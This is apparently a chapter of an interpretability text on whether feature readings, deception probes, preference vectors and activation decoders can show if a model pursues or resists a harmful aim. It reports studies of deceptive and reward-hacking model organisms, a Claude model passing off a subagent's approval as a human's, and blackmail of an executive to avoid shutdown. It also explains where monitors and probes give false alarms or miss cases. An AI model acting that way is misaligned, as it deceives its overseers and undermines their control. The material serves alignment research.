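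Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the position that attends, $g_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the position it may attend to, and $w_{ij}$ comes from the head's weights. The formula leaves out whatever the features fail to capture. The strengths can't be negative, so only $w_{ij}$ can make a term negative.

Goel and colleagues compared the relevant weights with those for 1,000 random pairs of features. The weight between "an answer is needed" and "correct answer" was strongly positive. The weight between a feature they call "refuse and redirect" and features for harmful content was 3.4 standard deviations below the average. "Refuse and redirect" had almost no interaction with "correct answer", so the refusal feature turns the heads away from harmful content, not from correct answers in general.

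A made-up example shows how this can bring a model down to guessing. Suppose that the positive weight is 2, the negative weight is −3, and "an answer is needed" has a strength of 1:

| | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of "correct answer" | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Strength of harm | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attention score, refusal feature at 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Attention score, refusal feature at 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
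| The same, with harm on the wrong option raised to 1.0 | −0.4 | −2.8 |

When the refusal feature is on, the two options tie. Making the wrong option seem more harmful breaks the tie in favour of the right one.

When the researchers turned up the harm feature on the wrong option in the real model, accuracy rose from 48.1 to 81 per cent. A system attracted to harm should have chosen that option more often, so the experiment shows that the harm feature pushes the model away from an option in this choice. Turning down the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. However, turning down harm on the right option didn't reliably help, perhaps because the model detects harm through many features across many layers.

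The base version of the model, before its training as an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful sentence. Goel and colleagues don't know whether later training created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use. They have measured it in only one model, in the heads that select answers to multiple-choice questions. One attribution map of the coin-playing network shows what counts for and against success, but in a language model researchers have so far determined the signs of only a few pairs of features at a time.

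### Refusing to help and trying to prevent

Goel and colleagues looked for other features that interact negatively with "refuse and redirect", and found one for users who list their medical symptoms. Claude tends to send these users to a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis. The negative weight doesn't mean that Claude works to prevent symptoms.

The same caution applies to harm. An active refusal feature is good evidence that the model is about to decline a request, but much weaker evidence about what the model would bring about when nobody has made one. Suppose the leaking email assistant went through ordinary safety training before someone tampered with it. If a stranger asks it for the customer records, it might detect the harm and refuse, through the chain that these studies describe. An hour later it could still attach the same records to a routine email, and the features that produced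 the refusal might not be involved.

The absence of a refusal is just as hard to interpret. If the company's security team asks the protecting assistant how leaks usually happen, it should answer. While it does, its leak features will be active and its refusal features inactive. The leaking assistant might show much the same pattern while choosing a file to send.

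## What feature readings show in models with a known hidden aim

The two email assistants would be easier to study if the engineer already knew which was which. Researchers create such cases by training a model to have a known flaw or hidden aim, so that they can test detection methods on it. This kind of model is called a model organism. The Taboo players with a secret word were a mild example.

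Researchers know what they trained the model on and can measure what it does, but they have to infer what it is trying to achieve, so calling its aim "known" is slightly too strong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that had learned to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. The model may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. They argue that establishing the beliefs and motives of a model organism is about as hard as establishing those of an ordinary model.

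### "Reward" and "bias" on a sum about 17 times 23

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and to replies that advise drinking bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases and to hide this from users.

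*Verbalizable Representations* applied the Jacobian lens at the start of this model's replies. It did the same for a baseline model without the hidden objective, and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 words:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Model with the objective | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the biases | "What is 17 times 23?" | consistently | never |
| Touching on a bias | "Give me a recipe for banana bread" | consistently, with the highest counts | never |
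| About the model itself | "Tell me about yourself" | consistently | never |

The logit lens found neither word at the same positions.

Multiplication has nothing to do with the word "reward", and the baseline received the same prompts, so the difference must come from the training. This would be a useful lead for an auditor, but the two words name only the subject of the hidden objective. A model trained to notice and resist biased reward models might well have the same two words on its list, and the study had no such model for comparison. The researchers also knew which words to count, whereas an auditor would have to pick them out from "assistant", "bot", "prompt" and the other words on the list.

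### "Fraud" at the start of a coding reply

The other model organism cheats on coding tasks. Getting a high score without doing the task properly is called reward hacking. For example, a program might exit before the tests that are supposed to check it have run. MacDiarmid and colleagues built this model in three stages:

1. They trained it on synthetic documents that describe particular ways of cheating.
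2. They used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat often and also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained.
3. They gave it safety training, after which it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as a coding agent.

*Verbalizable Representations* compared the model after each stage with a clean baseline, using 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants reached the lens's top ten. They took readings at the colon just before the reply, at the word "I" when they supplied it as the reply's first word, and across the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply.

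One prompt asked for a function that checks credit-card numbers. At "I", the baseline's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt". After each of the three training stages, the list was full of words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". Across all 40 prompts, the deception words were strongly active at "I" after every stage and almost absent in the baseline. They were weaker over the model's own reply and didn't appear at all on prompts unrelated to coding.

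The forced "I" makes the model begin a sentence about itself, which it might not have done when asked to write a function. The lens lists words that the model is more likely to say later, so "secretly" could reflect a self-description the model has learned, whether or not the model was about to cheat.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the study, treats the words as a sign of a malicious goal. But the words alone can't establish this, because in two other cases from the same study, "fake" and "fraud" appeared both when a model detected a deception and when a model committed one. When Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, both words appeared in the lens, along with "injection", and Claude left the results out of its reply. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a subagent approve its own action and then presented the approval as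 a human's, both words appeared while it wrote the message.

Natural language autoencoders describe activations in sentences, which could distinguish pursuit of a concept from avoidance of it. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how reliable the details of these descriptions are by feeding them to the autoencoder's own reconstructing network. The correct description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a fluent description with one false claim, it won only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test used a single autoencoder and 35 descriptions, and the false claims were about the conversation, not the model's plans. The result may still apply to plans, because "the model is planning a fraud" and "the model is trying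 to stop a fraud" also differ in only one claim.

A coding request to check card numbers contains no fraud for the model to detect, so detection can't easily be an innocent explanation for the deception words, though the training documents might explain them.

### The words came before the reinforcement learning

The deception words were already substantially present after the first stage, when the model had read about cheating but had not yet practised it. Reinforcement learning strengthened them, and safety training partly weakened them.

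One interpretation is that the documents taught the model to associate coding, and perhaps itself, with trickery, and that it learned to cheat only later. The other is that the documents had already made it more inclined to cheat, and the lens detected this inclination.

Documents can certainly change what a model does. In a preliminary experiment, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, wrote one set of documents describing a Claude that often cheats and another describing a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of cheating, and both used the related keywords about equally often. The researchers then measured how often models cheated, and how often their written reasoning was about maximising reward:

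| Model and measure | Before (%) | After "Claude cheats" (%) | After "Claude never cheats" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, cheating | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Haiku, cheating | 4.1 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

The rows on cheating support the idea that documents can install a disposition. Whether the models cheated more or less depended on what the documents claimed, not just on their vocabulary. But one smaller model didn't cheat more after the documents that said Claude cheats, and another didn't cheat less after the documents that said Claude never does.

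After training on the documents that said Claude never cheats, both models mentioned reward more often in their written reasoning but cheated less. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the documents themselves, some of which say that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward. The measure doesn't cover activations, but the result should still worry anyone who reads features, because it shows that a concept can become more prominent while the behaviour it seems to point to becomes rarer.

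There is also some evidence that training on documents can have little effect on a model's behaviour until the model practises cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, and then used reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could cheat on. After training on the documents alone, the model misbehaved more than before on only one of their tests, in which it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. Broad misbehaviour increased when the model started cheating.

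Jose and Stastny also report that one set of documents linking cheating to misalignment affected the model's initial behaviour until MacDiarmid and colleagues diluted the set to 1 per cent of the training text. If the model that *Verbalizable Representations* examined came from such a diluted mix, the deception words appeared before any change in behaviour that those tests could detect.

Training on a narrow subject can also leave traces that have little to do with aims. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms on the first few tokens of random web text. Subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words read from the difference included "culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with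 cakes. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of these traces, so the researchers suspect the traces are a form of overfitting.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* similarly found that, in models trained for Taboo, linear probes could identify the secret word even while the model wrote about something else. Traces like these could explain why "reward" and "bias" appear when the question is about 17 times 23. They explain the coding model less well, because its deception words disappear when the prompt isn't about code.

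The comparison of stages shows that the deception words can appear without reinforcement learning, so finding them doesn't show that a model has practised cheating. It also doesn't show whether the model learned about cheating as a subject or learned an inclination to cheat, and both may be present. A better test would apply the lens to models trained on Hu and colleagues' two sets of documents. If "fraud" and "secretly" appeared only in the models trained on documents saying that Claude cheats, that would suggest the lens tracks the inclination. If the words appeared equally in both, they would reflect the subject.

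### What auditors needed besides features

For an auditing game, Marks and colleagues built the model that caters to reward models. Teams who didn't know the model's objective tried to find it, using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

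This is roughly what one would expect if features mostly provide leads. An auditor who finds a feature about reward models can search the data for documents that discuss them in connection with the model. Those documents can state whether the model pursues or avoids the concept, which the feature's label leaves out.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each tool helps to uncover hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, that it usually wouldn't admit to. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested version to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

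SAEs helped little with any type of model. The investigator received the features most active on 50 general prompts, after a language model removed positions where the features had no common theme. Five tools that use a model's internals, including SAEs, helped more on average when the hidden behaviour came from documents, raising success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. When the behaviour came from example conversations, success stayed at about 34 per cent. These tools therefore seem to help most when training on documents has made the behaviour easy to find, and an aim that arises another way might be harder to detect.

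The researchers give three reasons why a tool with useful output may not help the investigator. The investigator may use it too little, fail to separate signal from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The last problem is especially relevant to working out a goal's direction. For example, one hidden behaviour is opposition to AI regulation, and an investigator that finds a "regulation" feature still has to work out whether the model supports or opposes regulation. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do this better.

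An audit also has to avoid flagging benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag two benign ones. Two benign models are too few for a useful estimate of such an audit's false positive rate.

### Deception probes on honest text

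Researchers have measured false alarms more thoroughly for deception probes, and the way these probes are trained suggests why false alarms occur. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way to train them. Researchers instruct a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the start of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the". They train the probe to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations on the statement.

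Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes capture an intention to deceive. However, only one of the two instructions contains the word "deceptive", so a probe could also learn to detect the topic of deception, which would be present even in a company policy against it.

They note that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. An earlier online post, *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, found that a similar probe caught most lies but also responded to much else, as though it detected anything other than factual recall. On one set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had an AUC of 0.374. This is worse than guessing, and means the probe tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than dishonest ones. Its average over ten datasets was 0.689. Picking the best probe for each dataset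 after seeing the results raised the average only to 0.797.

For the email assistants, the most useful test would measure false alarms on texts that condemn deception, such as fraud policies and warnings about scams. Fiction and role-play are only rough substitutes, because writing them involves making things up, unlike writing a fraud policy.

A probe can also track something that only tends to accompany honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is true but breaks the formatting instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe that rates "[11]" as more truthful is tracking obedience. Two other tests checked whether probes track how likely a reply is, or what a character in the prompt believes.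 All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on data that included answers in conflict with instructions, passed all three, which suggests better training examples can fix much of the problem.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified information on records of an AI agent's work. Its AUC was 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8 per cent of the runs with falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. Neutral turns are also easier to tell from falsification than the honest work of an assistant that handles fraud reports all day. False alarms accumulate over a long run. If turns are independent, an engineer who uses the 2 per cent threshold and investigates every ten-turn run with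 at least one flagged turn will investigate about 18 per cent of innocent runs.

### The same denial from two models

A better comparison keeps the topic fixed and changes only whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telling FIBS* with two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. One has that goal, so its denial is a lie, and the other has a different goal, so its denial is honest. They removed the models' written reasoning, leaving transcripts with the same structure. Their probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the honest ones.

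The topic can't explain this result, because both models talk about the same goal. The researchers also didn't train the probe on these models. They used about 163,000 transcripts, most of them labelled by whether a model contradicted something already established in the conversation. An engineer could similarly ask both email assistants whether they try to leak customer records, and apply the probe when both say no.

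The engineer would have to suspect leaking in order to ask. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that earlier probes were ineffective in this setting, so success may depend on the particular probe and its training data. The results also rest on the assumption that a model trained towards a goal believes it has that goal. Smith and colleagues would want this established separately.

### How much "fraud" should change an estimate

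An invented example shows how weak a single feature can be as evidence. Suppose that 5 per cent of the systems an engineer inspects pursue fraud and the other 95 per cent guard against it. A "fraud" feature is active in 90 per cent of the pursuers and 80 per cent of the guards. If the engineer finds it active, the probability of pursuit is

$$P(\text{pursuit} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.045}{0.805} \approx 5.6\%$$

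The feature is active in nearly every pursuer, but it is almost as common in the guards, so finding it raises the estimate by only 0.6 percentage points.

A clean baseline can improve the ratio by excluding activity that the prompt would cause in any model. An innocent prompt can improve it further, because it gives a guard nothing to detect. All the rates in this table are again invented:

| Evidence | Pursuers (%) | Guards (%) | Ratio | Probability of pursuit (%) |
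|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fraud" active on a prompt about fraud | 90 | 80 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| The same, and inactive in the clean baseline | 30 | 10 | 3 | 13.6 |
| Active on an innocent prompt, and inactive in the baseline | 40 | 2 | 20 | 51.3 |
| The same, if the guards were trained on documents about fraud | 40 | 30 | 1.3 | 6.6 |

The evidence from the coding model is like that in the last two rows, since the prompts were innocent and the baseline showed almost nothing. Which row applies depends on how often the same words would appear in a model trained to prevent cheating. The traces of narrow training suggest that this rate could be well above 2 per cent. *Verbalizable Representations* compared the coding model only with a baseline that had no special training about cheating, and if the rate is that high, the comparison would mostly show that someone had trained the coding model on the subject.

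The probe from *Telling FIBS* caught 94 per cent of lies, with a false alarm rate of 3 per cent. If those rates held for the engineer's systems, a flagged denial would multiply the odds of pursuit by 94/3, or about 31, and raise the probability from 5 to 62 per cent. But the probe might do worse on unfamiliar systems. If it caught only 10 per cent of the lies there, with the same false alarm rate, a flagged denial would raise the probability to about 15 per cent, and an unflagged one would leave it close to 5 per cent.

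## Evidence that can show which way a goal points

To tell a system that pursues fraud from one that guards against it, an engineer needs a measurement that differs between them. The engineer might look for signs that the network treats something as good or bad, use a decoder that describes activations in whole sentences, or strengthen a concept and watch what the system does.

### "BUT" and "damn"

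Some of the words the Jacobian lens picks up express a reaction rather than a topic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose against its preferences. The researchers first asked the model to choose between outcomes on which people reasonably disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected.

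The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens right after "Option A" or "Option B". It was much weaker when the researchers had the model pick its preferred option, name the wrong capital city, or make an absurd choice for somebody else, such as having a cost-of-living campaigner opt for higher food prices. It was also much weaker in the base model, before training as an assistant.

The model's text gave little sign of an objection. In 88 per cent of cases it then argued for the option the researchers had imposed, and in 11 per cent it ended its reply. It argued for the wrong capitals and the campaigner's absurd choices only 3 per cent of the time.

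An engineer could run a similar test by starting both email assistants' replies with "I'll send the customer records". If the signal works there too, "BUT" should appear in the protecting assistant and not in the leaking one, even if "leak" is active in both. However, "BUT" shows only that something conflicts with the choice. It might also appear in the leaking assistant if that assistant expects someone to check its outgoing mail. Words such as "despite" and "although" also appeared after the factual errors, so an engineer who counted every such word would partly be measuring mistakes.

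Words of failure also appeared in the study's test with 40 concepts, in which models copied a sentence. The table shows how often these words reached the lens's top five:

| Model and instruction | Words beginning with "fail" (%) | "damn" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, "don't think about X" | 93 | 82 |
| Base model, "don't think about X" | 17 | 30 |
| Either model, "think about X" | 0 | 0 |

This looks like a sign of avoidance, since the forbidden concept is present and the model seems to register that as a failure. However, the concept reached the top five in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The researchers accept that the words might be a response to the instruction itself. One could test this by using a milder instruction that sometimes works and checking whether "damn" appears only when the concept does.

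### An emotion without an owner

Emotions might also show whether a system likes or dislikes what it detects. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. They used these stories to make a concept vector for each emotion, then removed directions that also vary in neutral text.

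The resulting vectors correlate with the model's preferences. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher the more strongly they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more strongly they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

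Steering also changed the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would then win about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added. So these vectors give some evidence of how much the model values an option, which the label "fraud" does not.

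An emotion vector doesn't identify whose emotion it is. The "afraid" vector is active when a user writes that someone is breaking into their flat. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whatever emotion is relevant at the current token, and do not persistently track the emotions of any one person or character, including the assistant. If "afraid" and "data leak" are active together, the assistant may be averse to leaks, or it may be reading an email from a worried customer.

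Their preference experiment partly avoids this problem because they ask the model how it would feel about an activity before taking readings on the words for that activity. Even then, the leaking assistant might be "afraid" of a leak because it could be caught, rather than because it wants to prevent one.

### A direction for preference

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to do, and used the choices to give each of 6,000 tasks a score. They then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activation at the end of the task's prompt, and called the direction it learned the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

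To see whether the vector tracks preferences or just topics, they took 500 harmful requests and wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic. They supplied replies that fulfilled the requests, and read the probe at the end of each reply. They did this once with the ordinary assistant and once after telling the model to play an evil character. For comparison, they trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that represents what a text is about. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones:

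| Probe | Ordinary assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The harmful tasks are the same in both columns, but the preference vector's reading changes sign with the character's aims. This is about the closest the literature comes to measuring which way a goal points.

This worked only in Gemma at the end of the reply, where the gap changed sign. At the end of the user's request in Gemma, and at both places in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. A character whose preferences weren't opposed to the assistant's also shrank the gap, so a small gap alone isn't evidence of an evil aim.

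Gilg and colleagues also told the models "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". Changes in the probe's score for cheese tasks closely matched changes in what the models chose, with a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt created conflicting preferences, for example when a model told that it loved cheese and found maths tedious was given a maths problem about cheese. Detecting the topic of cheese can't explain these results, because both prompts mention cheese.

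The preference vector can mislead in other ways. It separates true statements from false ones, so a high score might mean "true" rather than "wanted". It also tracks the preferences of whatever character the model is playing. Adding the vector made the evil character more evil but didn't measurably make the ordinary assistant evil.

The hardest problem for the email case is that someone changed the leaking assistant's weights, while most of these experiments changed only the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the normal model still worked somewhat on a version trained to hide malice in helpful advice. Its predictions correlated with that version's preferences at 0.25, even though the two versions' preferences correlated at −0.14. But in Qwen, probes essentially failed to transfer between the ordinary model and a version trained to be a sadist, in either direction. An engineer therefore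 can't assume that a preference vector from an honest copy will work on a tampered one.

### Decoders that write sentences

A sentence such as "the assistant is trying to stop a leak" can show which way a goal points, which a list of words leaves out. Two kinds of decoder produce sentences from activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two halves of a natural language autoencoder, both copies of the model under study, in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets, and the halves learn to turn activations into these summaries and back. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first half for descriptions $z$ from which the second half, $R$, can rebuild the activation $h$ accurately. Both halves work to reduce the error

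$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

An activation oracle answers questions instead. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations. The oracle receives an activation $v$ through a placeholder token, where the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at matching length:

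$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

They then tested oracles on information that did not appear in the text:

| Test | Oracle (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word in Taboo | 21 | 4 (best other interpretability tool) |
| A secret instruction given in code | 59 | 52 (best other interpretability tool) |
| Facts about invented people, open models | about 14 | about 5 (untrained decoder) |
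| Facts about invented people, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35 | about the same with less training |

Despite these improvements, most of the oracles' answers were still wrong in three of the four tests. Karvonen and colleagues note that an oracle often responds even when it has little evidence to support its answer.

In another test, they trained models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about sports, then gave an investigator the oracle's descriptions of what the training had changed. The investigator scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for naming the subject, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that the model was misaligned or that something was off, so the investigator typically identified the topic but not the model's stance. There may not have been much more to find, because most of the models behaved well on other subjects.

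Natural language autoencoders have done better in audits. They helped automated investigators find out why the model that caters to reward models misbehaves, without access to its training data. In a typical success, the investigator saw the model add chocolate to a recipe, then read decoded descriptions that identified this as a known bias of reward models. The descriptions identified the concept, but the evidence that the model was catering to the bias came from its behaviour. The grading also counted a report as successful if it established that the model had knowledge of the biases, which would also be true of a model trained to resist them.

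The descriptions also contain many invented claims. One description of a text about Korean history included a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several tokens. But they could check only claims about the input, since nobody can look up what the model was planning.

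Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims with extensions that include reading several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can make the decoders worse at some auditing tasks. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) offers a standard way to check descriptions claim by claim.

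### Would the decoder get "avoid" right?

A decoder is useful here only if it reliably distinguishes "trying to stop a leak" from "trying to cause a leak". There doesn't seem to be a published error rate for this, and the way autoencoders learn gives some reason to worry that a decoder might confuse the two.

Denamganaï measured how much worse the rebuilt activation becomes when the description is wrong. Swapping in the description of a different activation increased the error by 23.86 degrees, while changing one claim to a false one increased it by only 0.06 degrees. If reversing an aim is like changing one claim, training hardly penalises a decoder for getting the aim backwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a good rebuild shows that a description picks out the right activation, but not that the activation does what the description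 claims, which takes an intervention to test.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) added and subtracted activations, in the style of "king minus man plus woman", and decoded the result. The descriptions almost never mentioned the subtracted word, while they mentioned one added word in 27 to 34 per cent of cases and the other in 45 to 78 per cent. The decoder therefore responds to whether a word is added or subtracted. But a model told not to think about aquariums represents the concept weakly rather than negatively, so a decoder can pass this test and still miss avoidance. In the Gemma replication, the decoder mostly left out the forbidden concept.

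An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and base its answer on that text, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The two email assistants receive the same text, so an oracle that does this would give the same answer for both. The wording of the question can also bias the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that small changes of wording shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

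Giving the oracle a fixed list of possible answers may help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence about a secret word. The best method was to list the candidate words and have the oracle score each one, which also made all four oracles more accurate. An engineer could have an oracle score "prevent a leak" and "cause a leak" in the same way. Running this test on many models with known, opposite aims, all reading the same text, would give the missing error rate.

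### A two-by-two test

A better experiment varies the aim and the concept separately. The engineer takes one assistant known to cause leaks and one known to prevent them, and shows each of them a file of customer records and a lunch menu. This gives four average activations:

| File | Aim: cause leaks | Aim: prevent leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | $a_{1+}$ | $a_{1-}$ |
| Lunch menu | $a_{0+}$ | $a_{0-}$ |

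Comparing the rows shows the effect of the concept. Comparing the two activations in the top row shows the effect of the aim, but also any other lasting difference between the assistants, such as traces of their training documents. Subtracting the same comparison for the menu removes differences that are there whatever the file:

$$D = (a_{1+} - a_{1-}) - (a_{0+} - a_{0-})$$

The engineer can then repeat this for fraud, violence and other concepts. If the differences all point in a similar direction, that direction may represent pursuit in general. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar method for negation, with pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they were negated. The cheese experiment is even closer to this method, because it combines both loving and hating cheese with tasks that involve cheese and tasks that don't.

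All this still shows only what accompanies an aim. To find out what the leak concept does in a suspect assistant, the engineer strengthens it while the assistant reads the menu, and records whether the assistant becomes more willing to send the menu out:

| System | Leak concept on customer records | Preference reading on customer records | Effect of strengthening "leak" on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
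| Pursuer | active | higher than on the menu | more likely to send it |
| Avoider | active | lower than on the menu | less likely to send it |
| Only recognises leaks | active | about the same | no change |

The last column should separate the three systems, as it did in the toy case with one harm feature and two options.

Steering can greatly change a model's choices. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of another. The chance that Gemma picked the first task ranged from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent, depending on the direction and strength of the steering. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The same method did not produce a similar change in Qwen. This experiment also steered preference itself, whereas the two-by-two test steers a concept to find out how the system values it. The experiment on Claude 3.5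 Haiku's refusals did steer a concept, and strengthening the harm feature pushed the model away from an option.

### When steering only primes the word

Strengthening a concept usually makes a model more likely to mention it. If the engineer strengthens "leak" and the assistant starts writing about leaks, it may seem to be pursuing them when it is only repeating the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a decoder's description of a half-finished poem and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", but the edit might only have made those words more likely.

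Another of their experiments largely avoids the problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the decoder's descriptions and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had not introduced any number. The original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, so the result may not be robust, but the design is worth copying because the outcome is a choice that doesn't involve saying the word.

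Even a choice between two files can suffer from priming, because strengthening anything on the menu may draw attention to the menu. Suppose that the concept's value to the system changes the menu's score by $w$, and that extra attention raises it by $p$. If the engineer asks which file to send, the total change is $w + p$. If the engineer asks which file to keep back, the value works the other way and the change is $-w + p$. With invented numbers:

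| System | $w$ | $p$ | "Which file should go out?" | "Which file should stay here?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer | +1 | 1.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Avoider | −1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| Only recognises leaks | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

If only the first question is asked, all three systems seem to move towards the leak. Taking half the difference between the two answers cancels the priming and leaves $w$. This works only if priming is equally strong for both questions and the assistant interprets the second one correctly. Since models often mishandle "not", it is safer to ask which file should stay than which file should not go out.

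Priming also makes a move toward an option weaker evidence than a move away from it. Priming can look like pursuit, but it can't easily explain why a system moves away from an option when the concept gets stronger. The main alternative explanation for moving away is that the steering has garbled the option, which the engineer can check by adding an unrelated concept at the same strength.

### A system that suspects a test

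A system's choices can also depend on whether it represents the situation as real. *Verbalizable Representations* placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented company where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before the model replied, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", but the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs, it still refused and argued that blackmail is wrong.

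So the list of threatening words was a poor guide to what the model would do, and its behaviour in the unaltered test was an incomplete guide. An engineer who uses the two-by-two test on a suspect assistant should repeat it with such directions removed, and treat a change in the result as a warning sign. Removing them puts the model in an unnatural state, so 13 in 180 isn't an estimate of how often it would blackmail a real person.

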